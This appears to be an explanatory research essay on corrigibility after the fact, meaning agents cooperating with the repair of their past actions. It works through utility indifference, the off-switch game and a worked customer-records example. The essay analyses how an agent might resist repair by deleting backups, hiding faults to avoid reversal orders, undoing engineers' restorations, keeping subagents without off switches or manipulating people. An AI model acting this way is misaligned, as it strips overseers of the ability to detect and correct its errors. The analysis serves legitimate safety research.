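# Corrigibility after the fact: agents that cooperate with the repair of their past actions

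## From stopping an agent to repairing what it did

Corrigibility, in AI safety research, is the property of an agent that tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it, even when its goals give it a reason to resist. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as a language model that can edit files, send messages and make payments. Research on corrigibility has dealt mostly with switching an agent off or changing its goals. These corrections act on the agent but do not restore a file it has overwritten or recall a message it has sent, so an agent that halts on command can still leave all its mistakes in place. Repairing those mistakes is a separate problem, which requires that someone learn of them, that the means of repair survive, and that the agent help or at least not interfere.

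### The 2015 definition

The standard definition comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its creators regard as a correction, despite a rational agent's default incentives to resist. The researchers had in mind agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest number on average. Their four informal criteria for corrigibility are as follows.

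1. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It should tend to mend safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

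Later work often uses the term "principal" where the 2015 paper has programmers. The principal is the person or group entitled to correct the agent, and in practice there are usually several. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with the failures of agents built on language models, lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator and the end user. Their interests may conflict over repairs. For example, a company might prefer to correct a customer's records quietly, while the customer would want to know that the records had been wrong. The same work distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. The distinction matters for repair because an order to undo something can itself be an attack, as when a thief asks an agent to restore a log to its state before the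 theft.

All four criteria concern the agent or the controls over it. The 2015 paper discusses what the agent has already done to its surroundings only near the end, as an open question about what "shut down" means. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that has begun to construct a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days, which is hardly what the person who pressed the button wanted. They were also wary of any shutdown rule that requires the agent to dispose of dangerous materials, since a capable agent might satisfy the letter of the rule in a way nobody intended. Stopping and cleaning up can therefore conflict, because cleaning up requires further action, possibly by the same agent that has just gone wrong.

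### Shutdown buttons and abort buttons

Yudkowsky, one of the paper's authors, later gave a simpler example of this gap in *Abortable plans* (2016). An AI has to paint a car pink, and does it by building microscopic machines that copy themselves and apply the paint. When somebody presses its working shutdown button, the AI suspends itself, but the machines it has already made may carry on.

One could read the fourth criterion as covering this case, if the machines count as subsystems that must also obey the shutdown command. But machines that shut down on command remain in the paint and wherever else they have spread. An AI with an abort button has instead designed the machines from the outset so that a single instruction, at any moment, makes them and all their copies destroy themselves, with hardly any further effort by the AI. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable when the part already carried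 out and the abort procedure together have very little net effect on the world.

Most of the work in an abortable plan has to be done before anyone gives the order to abort. If an AI builds its machines without a self-destruct mechanism, it cannot make up for this by cooperating later. Abort procedures are also limited as a general model of correction, because they cover only the effects that the planner foresaw. An agent that did not know its paint was toxic would not have planned for contaminated groundwater. Abort procedures are also meant for stopping a plan midway, but many errors are discovered only after the task is complete and other people have begun to rely on the result. Repair is a broader concept that covers any action taken after an error to move the world towards how it would have been without it. A repair order is the principal's instruction to take such action.

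### What it means to fix a consequence

Max Harms, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines an agent as corrigible when it robustly acts to give its principal the power to fix flaws in its structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions. The principal must be free to do this without the agent steering the choice. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to large AI models, as part of a wider proposal to make such empowerment a model's only overriding goal, and asks that a model's actions be easy to reverse and abort. By this standard, the car-painting AI has failed if its principal has no way to get rid of the machines, even if the AI shut down promptly.

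Harms also describes fixing a consequence as changing the world afterwards so that it resembles how things would have gone if the agent had acted differently or had done nothing. Those alternatives can lead to different repairs. If an agent books a flight to the wrong city, cancelling it for a full refund comes close to restoring the situation in which the agent did nothing. But if the agent had done the task properly, the traveller would have a ticket to the right city, and that flight may have sold out in the meantime. A principal who says only "undo it" hasn't specified which outcome they want the repair to approximate.

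The repaired world can resemble the counterfactual but cannot match it exactly. Every event has some effect on every later event, as *Low impact*, a wiki article on agents that avoid large side effects, points out; even the twitch of a thumb very slightly disturbs atoms on the far side of the galaxy. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small disturbances also grow, so a butterfly's wingbeat can determine whether there is a hurricane a year later. Harms draws the same conclusion from thermodynamics and chaos, but adds that some consequences are much easier to correct than others. Anyone who judges a repair therefore has to decide which differences matter. A restored customer record needs its original contents but not its original position on the disk. It is much harder to decide which differences matter for a news story or a hiring decision.

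Repair also requires a choice between restoring an earlier state and reaching the counterfactual, which lawyers have long had to face. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body, set out two definitions of restitution in its commentary on what states owe after a wrongful act. The narrower definition is re-establishing the situation that existed before the act, and the broader one is establishing the situation that would have existed if the act had never happened. A state that seizes goods and returns them a year later has satisfied the narrower definition, but the owner has lost a year's use of them. The Commission adopted the narrower definition because it requires only an assessment of facts, with no inquiry into a hypothetical history. The state must still make full reparation, which can include compensation for the lost year.

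The same difference can appear in computing when someone restores a backup. Suppose an agent deletes a set of accounts on Monday night, and on Wednesday an engineer restores the whole system to its state on Monday afternoon. The accounts return, but everything that customers entered on Tuesday disappears. To recover both, the engineer has to rewind the system, remove the error and then replay Tuesday's entries, which is possible only if a log of them survives. Even after a good replay, a customer may have read and answered a message that no longer exists in the repaired version, and the engineer can only explain what happened.

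People can check an earlier state, at least where a record exists. The counterfactual is closer to what the injured party has lost, but someone has to estimate it, and if the agent does, it can skew the estimate to make its own work look better.

The Commission's limits on restitution are also useful. A state need not restore what is permanently lost or destroyed, or make restitution when the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Legal and practical difficulties do not count as impossibility, even if overcoming them takes special effort. Under the same rule, an agent would not be allowed to report that a deletion is irreversible just because recovery is laborious.

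### What undoing an action takes

How close a repair can get to its target depends heavily on the action. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort the actions of language-model agents into four classes. They focus on users who change their instructions while an agent is working, but the classes apply equally well to errors, since in both cases something the agent has done conflicts with what the principal now wants.

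| Class | What undoing it takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action left the world unchanged | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An exact inverse, usually cheap | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A further action that leaves an acceptable state, always at some cost | Booking a ticket, then cancelling it for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or only one at prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

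(In ordinary computing usage an idempotent action is one whose repetition changes nothing further, though the first time may change a great deal. Zhai and colleagues reserve the word for actions that do not alter the outside world at all.)

From these definitions they derive that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no method of planning can avoid the cost of compensation. Once it has taken a conflicting irreversible action, it cannot satisfy the new instructions in full. A more capable model would not change this, but different tools would help, such as a cancellation function in a booking service, and so would a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until last. The proof does little more than restate the definitions, so its conclusions hold only if each action is put in the right class.

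That is harder than the table makes it look, because the class of an action depends on its circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists. Creating one is reversible until another program reads it and acts on the contents. A correction may compensate for an email with the wrong meeting time, but not for one that gave away a password. Repair usually gets harder with time, because backups expire, cancellation deadlines pass, and recipients act on what they have read. An agent may therefore make a reversible action irreversible just by keeping quiet about an error for a week.

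Zhai and colleagues also propose a single figure, the reversibility ratio, for how hard a task is to revise. It is the share of the available tools whose actions are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of all tools)

With eight tools, six of them idempotent or reversible, ρ is 0.75. They infer that if an agent takes *n* actions, on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* of them, here a quarter, will cause an unavoidable loss if they turn out to conflict with a revision. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For an agent that reads fifty files and sends one email, the share is far below a quarter. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, and one irreversible payment can matter more than many cancelled bookings.

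### Four parts of cooperation

An agent can cooperate with the repair of its past actions in four ways. It can disclose the error to the principal or user. It can preserve the backups, records and access that a repair would need. It can refrain from obstructing a repair by others. And it can carry out the repair itself.

An agent may cooperate with some parts of a repair and not others. Suppose an agent has overwritten a company's price list. It might admit the mistake only after purging the old versions, when the admission is of little use. It might keep every old version but say nothing, so no one orders a repair. It might let an engineer restore the list, then run its update again an hour later and wipe out the engineer's work. It might also restore the list in secret. The prices would then be right, but the company would not learn that its agent makes errors of this kind and could do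 nothing to prevent the next one.

The 2015 criteria include versions of all four, but mostly apply them to the agent's controls. The ban on deception and the duty to report a broken button correspond to disclosure, and the duty to preserve the programmers' ability to intervene corresponds to preserving repairability. Tolerating correction corresponds to non-obstruction, and assisting it corresponds to carrying out the repair. Soares and colleagues preferred assistance to tolerance, but it is less clear that assistance is better for repairs. A principal may not want an agent that has just damaged a database to keep working in it. Carrying out a repair also takes skill, so a willing agent can still fail at it. Disclosure is harder to do without, because the agent may be the only one that knows what it did.

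Formal work has also begun to treat parts of corrigibility separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent separate scores for obeying commands, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth and having a low impact, in addition to its task score. It also shows that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent, so an agent can respond to every human intervention and still produce bad outcomes, or ignore human control and still do good on balance. Cooperation with repair can also produce bad outcomes, because an agent that faithfully carries out an order may add a second error to the first if the principal has misjudged what went wrong.

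No one kind of evidence covers all four parts. Formal argument can establish whether an agent with a given goal would gain by obstructing a repair or letting the backups lapse, but not whether deployed models resemble that agent. Experiments can test how honest real models are about their errors and how well they repair them, but only in situations the experimenters have devised. Surveys are the natural evidence for what counts as a repair and which remaining differences people can accept. Incident records, such as accounts of agents that deleted databases, show which backups and permissions were missing when people needed them. They are a poor guide to how often such errors happen, because an error fixed within minutes seldom leads to a public report. Training studies test whether developers can teach a model to disclose and repair its errors, and whether the model also does so for errors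 unlike those in the training.

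## Why an agent with a goal might resist having its results reversed

An agent that maximises expected utility works towards the outcome it ranks highest among those it can reach. Reversing its results usually leaves a world it ranks lower, so it has a reason to refuse a repair order, even if it feels no attachment to those results. If it foresees the order, it also has a reason to act earlier, by making the reversal impossible or the order less likely.

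Knowing that its principal regards a result as a mistake lowers an agent's ranking of that result only if the agent's utility function refers to what the principal wants. Soares and colleagues made the same point about goals. An agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal still judges the change by the goal it has, and so judges it badly.

An agent can also keep resisting repair after it has stopped resisting shutdown. The usual argument is that an agent would resist shutdown because it must keep running to reach its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Once the agent has delivered the coffee, that reason no longer applies, but the agent may still have a reason to stop anyone from pouring the coffee away. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), an analysis of when agents would try to weaken human control, sets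 aside goals that an agent can complete by delegating or by starting an irreversible process that no longer needs it. Like the car-painting AI, an agent with such a goal could accept shutdown and leave its effects in place.

### The company's old records

Suppose a company has an agent convert its customer records to a new format. The agent can then keep the old copy or delete it, which frees some storage. A lasting conversion is worth 10 to the agent if the copy is deleted and 9 if the copy is kept. The agent expects the company to order a reversal with probability 0.2. Engineers can carry out that order only if the copy still exists, and restoring the old records leaves the agent with 0.

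Keeping the copy: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

Deleting the copy: 10

This agent would delete the copy even if there were no chance of repair, because deleting it is worth 10 and keeping it is worth 9. The chance of repair widens the gap from 1 to 2.8, which matters when something weighs against deletion. Suppose the developers subtract 2 from the agent's utility whenever it deletes a backup. With no chance of repair, the agent would then keep the copy, because deletion would be worth 8 and keeping it 9. But the chance of repair lowers the value of keeping the copy to 7.2, so the agent still deletes it.

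Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this for shutdown buttons. If the agent gets too little utility after someone presses the button, it will give up some utility to make a press less likely. In the records example, the agent would give up as much as 1.8 of its 9 to rule out a reversal. It could also resist without destroying anything. Suppose it has no permission to delete the copy but can hide a fault in the conversion, which cuts the probability of a reversal order from 0.2 to 0.05. Keeping the copy is then worth 8.55 instead of 7.2, a gain of 1.35.

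These figures assume that the agent cannot defy a repair order. If it could, keeping the copy would be worth 9 again, and the prospect of repair would give it no further reason to delete the copy. A control that only forces agents to comply with repair orders may therefore cause them to resist earlier, before anyone is watching for it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same pattern in a model of shutdown. A faulty system that was hard-coded to always obey the shutdown instruction avoided the state in which people could give that instruction. Designs that compensate the agent for a reversal are instead meant to remove its incentive to resist.

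### How the goal changes the answer

The agent in this example values having the records stay converted, which is a lasting state of the world. Other goals give different results with the same numbers.

| What the agent values | Keeping the copy | Deleting the copy | Part of the gap due to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that stay converted | 7.2 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Reward collected on completion | 9 | 10 | 0 |
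| Having done the job in a certain way | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Records that are converted at a deadline, if half of any orders come before it | 8.1 | 10 | 0.9 |

An agent that collects its reward on completion loses nothing when the company later reverses the work, so it has no reason to resist. It has no reason to help either, and if helping takes time that it could spend earning more reward, it does better to leave the repair to others. If the company rewards the agent again for redoing a reversed conversion, the agent gains from provoking reversals, and keeping the copy is worth 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 10.8. If the company takes the reward back after a reversal, the agent is again in the position shown in the first row.

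An agent that values only having acted in a certain way loses nothing from the reversal itself, because later events cannot change how it acted. Whether it cooperates depends on which conduct it values. It has a reason to cooperate if that conduct includes following repair orders and leaving backups alone, but it may refuse if that conduct includes keeping a promise to customers that their records will stay in the new format. An agent with the slightly different goal of having a log that shows it acted well does value a lasting state, and could falsify the log or block corrections to it.

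An agent whose goal has a deadline has reason to resist a reversal only until the deadline passes. If it values the state of the records at midnight on Friday, it has no reason to oppose a reversal on Saturday. Before the deadline, the easiest way for it to resist may be to keep quiet about a fault.

Whether an agent resists a reversal depends on whether the reversal could still set back its goal. Many ordinary instructions give an agent goals that a reversal could set back, because a company that asks for converted records normally wants them to stay converted.

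### The off-switch game

So far the agent has been certain of what its results are worth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but does not know exactly what the human's utility function is. The robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount *U* to the human, and it has three options. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

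A rational human allows the action when *U*, its value to the human, is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If it thinks *U* could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The robot treats the human's decision as evidence about the action. A lightning strike that shut the robot down would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have reason to guard against it.

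In the records example, deleting the old copy corresponds to bypassing the switch. Suppose the agent now aims to benefit the company. It believes there is a 0.8 probability that the conversion is sound, in which case the values are 10 and 9 as before, and a 0.2 probability that the conversion corrupted the records, in which case leaving them corrupted is worth −20. The company can tell whether the records are corrupt, and it orders a reversal only if they are.

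Keeping the copy: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2

Deleting the copy: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Keeping the copy is worth the same as before, but the value of deletion has fallen from 10 to 4. The agent now receives the order only when it would also choose the reversal if it had the company's information.

Repair differs from shutdown in that people decide after the effects have begun, and only if they notice a problem. Suppose the company would notice only half of all corrupted conversions. The damage would then go unrepaired in one case in ten, and keeping the copy would be worth 5.2. If the agent reports what it changed so that the company can check, the value returns to 7.2. Uncertainty about the value of its work thus gives the agent a reason to disclose its changes as well as to keep backups.

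### When an uncertain agent still resists

This result depends on the people who give the order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They derived a formula for the robot's gain from waiting, Δ, when its belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

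Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises with *U*, a rough measure of how well the human judges. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement favour waiting, but a confident robot has reason to bypass the switch if the human often overrides it.

The same thing happens in the records example. If the company makes the wrong decision with the same probability *e* whether the conversion is sound or corrupt, keeping the copy is worth 7.2 − 11.2*e*, and the agent prefers to delete it once *e* exceeds about 29 per cent. But if the agent is 95 per cent sure that the conversion is sound, it prefers deletion at an error rate of just over half a per cent. So an agent that is nearly always right would delete the copy to protect its work, even from people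 who are quite careful.

More uncertainty would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that when the human's rationality is limited, an agent stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. They also showed that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently next time. Repair can involve such choices, for example between restoring old records at once and keeping a week of new entries.

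Agents often know more about their own work than anyone else does, which can also lead them to resist reversal. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. An agent asked to reverse a conversion might know of a dependency that the engineers have missed. It could tell them, but if it cannot convince them, it has a reason to obstruct the order.

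Carey objects that the agent's starting assumptions may be wrong. In Carey's model, one system in ten has a sign error in its reward function. Half the time, the error makes a faulty system assign a value of 54 to an action that is worth −50 to the human, while the safe alternative is worth 1. The system takes the harmful action whatever the human recommends, and then ignores the instruction to shut down. These cases make up 5 per cent of the total but lower the human's expected result by 2.5. Because the human can never gain more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

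The theorems about deference do not cover this system, because they require the agent to have correct beliefs about what the human's behaviour reveals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also points out that the off-switch result presupposes an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. Such assumptions are particularly doubtful for repair, because people usually order a repair when something has gone wrong, and the fault may lie in the agent's model of what they want.

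### Fully updated deference

Even if an agent starts with the right uncertainty about its goal, that uncertainty may not last. The wiki article *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an agent that defers because people know something about its ideal goal that it does not. Its best plan may be to learn this by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer and can pursue its best estimate directly. An agent that expects to reach this point also has a reason to resist correction now, so that it can act on what it will learn.

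The obvious remedies conflict. An agent designed to believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal has no reason to defer to people, but if human behaviour does reveal something, the agent can learn from it. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the agent averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if it had a single fixed utility function.

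An agent that expects to learn whether its past action was right may preserve the means of repair but take the decision away from its principal. Suppose customer complaints will show the agent within a month whether its conversion is sound, and the company makes the wrong decision one time in ten. The agent's expected value is 6.08 if it leaves the old copy with the company, and 7.2 if it moves the copy to a place that only it can reach and decides for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in their own result, since a robot that can learn about its objective in other ways may disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

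This would do little harm if the agent always learned the right lesson, but it is dangerous when a fully updated agent started from a faulty assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. Soares and colleagues had earlier imagined an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people. In both cases, the agent learns only about what its designers left uncertain, so learning doesn't correct the mistake in what they took as given.

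An agent's uncertainty about whether it will carry out its goal correctly may support cooperation for longer than uncertainty about what people want. Clark notes that an agent can be certain of its goal and still value correction if it expects overseers to catch its mistakes. The records agent might know exactly what correct records look like and still expect the engineers to find corrupted entries that it had missed. Learning more about what people want would not remove this reason to cooperate, though Clark adds that the reason weakens as the agent becomes more competent. It also fails if the agent overestimates its competence, as an agent with an undetected error might well do.

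### From incentives to behaviour

All of these results concern idealised agents. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about shutdown, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its six assumptions. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if its shutdown button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. An agent that values its own conduct can violate this assumption, and so can one that objects to deleting a backup to escape a repair. Thorstad also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences, giving the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer its conversion to stand unless its principal asks for a reversal.

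Even if an agent has an incentive to resist, it may not act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that values both converting a company's records and the company's control over them may keep the copy needed to undo the conversion. Whether it does depends on how much it values each, which the general argument does not specify. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but also proves that no such generally useful aim can rank every pair of options. In many situations,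 therefore, the idea does not predict what an agent will do.

Trained models may fit neither of the agents in the records example. Clark observes that current training methods adjust a model's behaviour against fixed measures of reward and do not build in the explicit uncertainty about its goal that the off-switch game requires. Training also does not guarantee a stable utility function like the plain maximiser's. The argument suggests that experiments on such models should vary the chance of a reversal. A model that deletes old copies only to save space should do so equally often whatever that chance is, while one that protects its results should delete them more often when it expects an order to restore them.

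## Utility indifference when the order is to repair

An agent resists a repair order because it expects the order to reduce its utility. Utility indifference is a design that compensates the agent for this loss, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the order. The idea began with a more drastic form of correction. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The threat alone achieves little, because a capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Utility indifference would remove its reason to do so.

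### Why two goals need balancing

Soares and colleagues modelled an agent that acts once, learns whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. A normal utility function, U_N, scores its ordinary task, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, takes over after a press. They needed to combine the two so that the agent, and any agent it built, would shut down on command, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. In all other respects, the agent should maximise U_N.

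The same structure fits a repair order if a repair utility, U_R, replaces U_S. In the records example, a lasting conversion is still worth 10 without the old copy and 9 with it, and the chance of an order is still 0.2. Let U_R be 8 if the old copy still exists when the order comes, so that the agent can restore the records, and 0 if it does not. An agent that simply switches from U_N to U_R when the order comes faces these values:

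Keeping the copy: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8

Deleting the copy: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

This agent keeps the copy, but it still does better without the order, which would leave it with 8 instead of 9. If it can reduce the probability of an order to 0.05 by hiding a fault, keeping the copy is worth 8.95. A higher reward for repair creates the opposite problem. If U_R is 12, the agent does best to make the order certain, perhaps by corrupting some records and letting the company find them. Soares and colleagues proved an equivalent result for shutdown, and warned that an agent with too much to gain from having its shutdown button pressed might do harm on purpose to make that happen.

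A repair utility of exactly 9 would balance the two cases for an agent that keeps the copy, but only until its prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it far more to lose from shutdown. The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues adapted a technique from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which presents an indifferent agent with no motive to manipulate how it acquires its values. According to Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), the technique's main insight is that designers need not work out the right balance beforehand, because the agent can compute it when the button is pressed.

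### The compensation term

In the version by Soares and colleagues, with U_R in place of U_S, the agent maximises U_N if no order comes and U_R + f(a) if one does. Here *a* is the agent's first action, such as deleting the copy, and f is the compensation:

f(a) = E[U_N | no order; a] − E[U_R | order; a]

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected if no order had come, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from the repair.

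| | Keeping the copy | Deleting the copy |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if no order comes | 9 | 10 |
| U_R if the order comes | 8 | 0 |
| Compensation f | 9 − 8 = 1 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Total if the order comes | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Expected value | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 9 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 |

The agent now gets the same total with or without an order, so it gains nothing by hiding a fault. But its total is 10 if it deletes the copy and 9 if it keeps it, so it deletes the copy. Deletion lowers its repair utility by 8 and raises its compensation by 9, so it is better off by 1 even if the order comes.

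When the order comes, the agent obeys. Its compensation depends only on its first action, which it can no longer change, so it does whatever U_R ranks highest. It has no copy left to restore from, but if U_R also rewarded a partial reconstruction from old invoices, the agent would try hard to produce one.

Soares and colleagues proved that before the order such an agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes no order will come. So it keeps backups, logs and access only if they are worth keeping for its ordinary task. The same property makes the design attractive, because it doesn't reduce performance until someone gives an order. But keeping a backup takes resources, and the agent won't spend any just to prepare for a possible order.

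Indifference still helps in one respect. A penalty of 2 for deleting a backup did not stop the plain maximiser, but it stops the indifferent agent, because keeping the copy is worth 9 and deleting it 8. However, the developers have to know in advance what to protect.

The flaw matters more for repair than for shutdown. Carey and Everitt (2023) showed in *Human Control* that utility indifference ensures that an agent obeys a shutdown instruction under several assumptions, including that the agent can still obey however it has acted before. A program on a single computer can nearly always stop, but restoring something takes materials, which the agent may have destroyed long before the order.

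### Setting the order from outside

Under causal indifference, the agent evaluates each action as if something outside its control decided whether the order comes, and it gives each of the two cases a fixed weight. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) builds this from a rare random event. A hidden mechanism blocks the button with a very small probability, presses it with an equally small probability, and otherwise does nothing. The agent can see whether the button goes down but not why, and its utility function counts only the cases in which the mechanism acts. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in those cases, so the agent has no reason to do either, but it does have a reason to prepare for both outcomes.

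With *w* as the weight on the order, the value of an action is:

V(a) = (1 − w) E[U_N | do(no order); a] + w E[U_R | do(order); a]

The notation "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that an outside intervention fixes the event. With *w* at 0.2, the values for the records are:

Keeping the copy: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8

Deleting the copy: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0

The copy survives. The figures are the same as for simple switching, but 0.2 is now a constant rather than a probability that the agent could influence, so hiding a fault would leave the value of keeping the copy at 8.8.

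The agent's choice switches at the weight that makes the two values equal:

10(1 − w) = 9(1 − w) + 8w

1 − w = 8w

w = 1/9

The agent keeps the copy if the weight *w* is above 1/9 and deletes it if *w* is below that. More generally, if the means of repair cost *c* to keep and are worth *r* once an order comes, the agent keeps them when *w* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *r*). If keeping the copy cost 3 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 3/11, or about 0.27, and an agent with a weight of 0.2 would delete the copy instead of keeping it.

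Designers therefore have to choose the weight carefully. Taylor points out that putting almost all of it on the case without an order brings back a variant of utility indifference. Designers could also set the weight to the actual probability of an order. Carey and Everitt add the two cases, which for the records gives 17 for keeping the copy and 10 for deleting it. The scale of U_R also matters, whereas under utility indifference the compensation cancelled it. If the designers had scored a restoration at 0.8 instead of 8, the agent would keep the copy only at a weight above 0.55.

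Designers also have to decide what U_R measures. If U_R counted the records the agent repairs, the agent could gain by damaging more of them beforehand, because it always gives some weight to the possibility that it will get to repair them. A function that scores the final state of the records avoids this.

Taylor notes that a causally indifferent agent will put off important decisions until it has seen whether the button is pressed. This helps with repair because the agent would convert the records and delete the old copy only after the time for orders had passed. But errors are often found late, and Taylor's button works only at one particular time. The design can be adapted to several times, so the designers' choice of times would in effect determine how long the agent keeps the backups.

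### Subagents that carry on

A subagent is a program or agent that another agent creates and that can keep acting after its creator stops. Soares and colleagues describe a construction project in which an agent writes the software for all the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely on a shutdown command takes a little extra work, which a utility-indifferent agent won't do because the compensation offsets any penalty in U_S for failing to stop, however severe.

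In the records example, the subagent could be a nightly job that converts any record still in the old format. Suppose that including a switch to turn the job off after a repair order lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. A utility-indifferent agent gets 9.9 with the switch and 10 without it, so it leaves the switch out. Even if the engineers restore the records from their own backup, the job will convert them again the next night.

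Causal indifference removes both this failure and the neglect of backups. If U_R is 8 only when the restored records stay restored, an agent that keeps the copy gets 0.8 × 8.9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.72 with the switch and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 without it. Carey and Everitt's result for causal indifference therefore needs a weaker assumption, that some course of action leaves the agent able to obey.

The protection extends only to effects that the repair utility covers. Holtman gives the example of a factory agent that must stop making petrol cars when it gets an order. If its utility function after the order penalises finished petrol cars, the agent has no reason to make sure it can stop a subagent that builds only petrol engines. Holtman also imagines that the agent has started and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for its cars. The agent can stop the subsidy, but it is unclear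 whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. Repairs often raise this question, because other people may have built on the result that the principal wants to reverse.

### False beliefs about the order

A utility-indifferent agent acts as if no order will come, even when it knows one will. In one of Holtman's simulations, such an agent interrupts production to improve its petrol-car line just before an order that makes the improvement useless. A records agent might likewise keep connecting new services to the converted records the day before a reversal it fully expects, which would leave the engineers with more to undo.

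A stranger consequence is that the agent can gain by arranging to receive orders when its luck is bad. Soares and colleagues describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected value is 5. But if it first builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the plan is worth 10 under the formula.

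Suppose the records agent knows a risky way to convert the records. It has a 1% chance of producing a result worth 12, and otherwise it ruins the records, which is worth 0. If the agent sets an alarm that brings a repair order after every failure, the method's value under the formula is 12, compared with 10 for a safe conversion. The agent would therefore choose the risky method and leave the failures to the engineers. A causally indifferent agent would not, because the alarm cannot change the fixed weights. Even if it kept a copy, it would value the risky method at only 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 8, or about 1.7.

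This agent would raise an alarm only about the failures that its own utility function counts as failures. By the same reasoning, it would want to disable an audit that leads to repair orders for work that U_N rates highly. Errors in that work may be the ones the company most needs to hear about, since the fault may lie in U_N itself.

Under causal indifference, the agent acts on a different false belief, that the order is unrelated to what people want. Taylor found that such an agent will accept bets that make sense only on that belief, and that it has a reason to stop people from resisting in other ways. In Taylor's example, people try to press the button, the button fails, and they turn to bombs. The agent cares about that case, so it prefers to prevent the bombing, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically.

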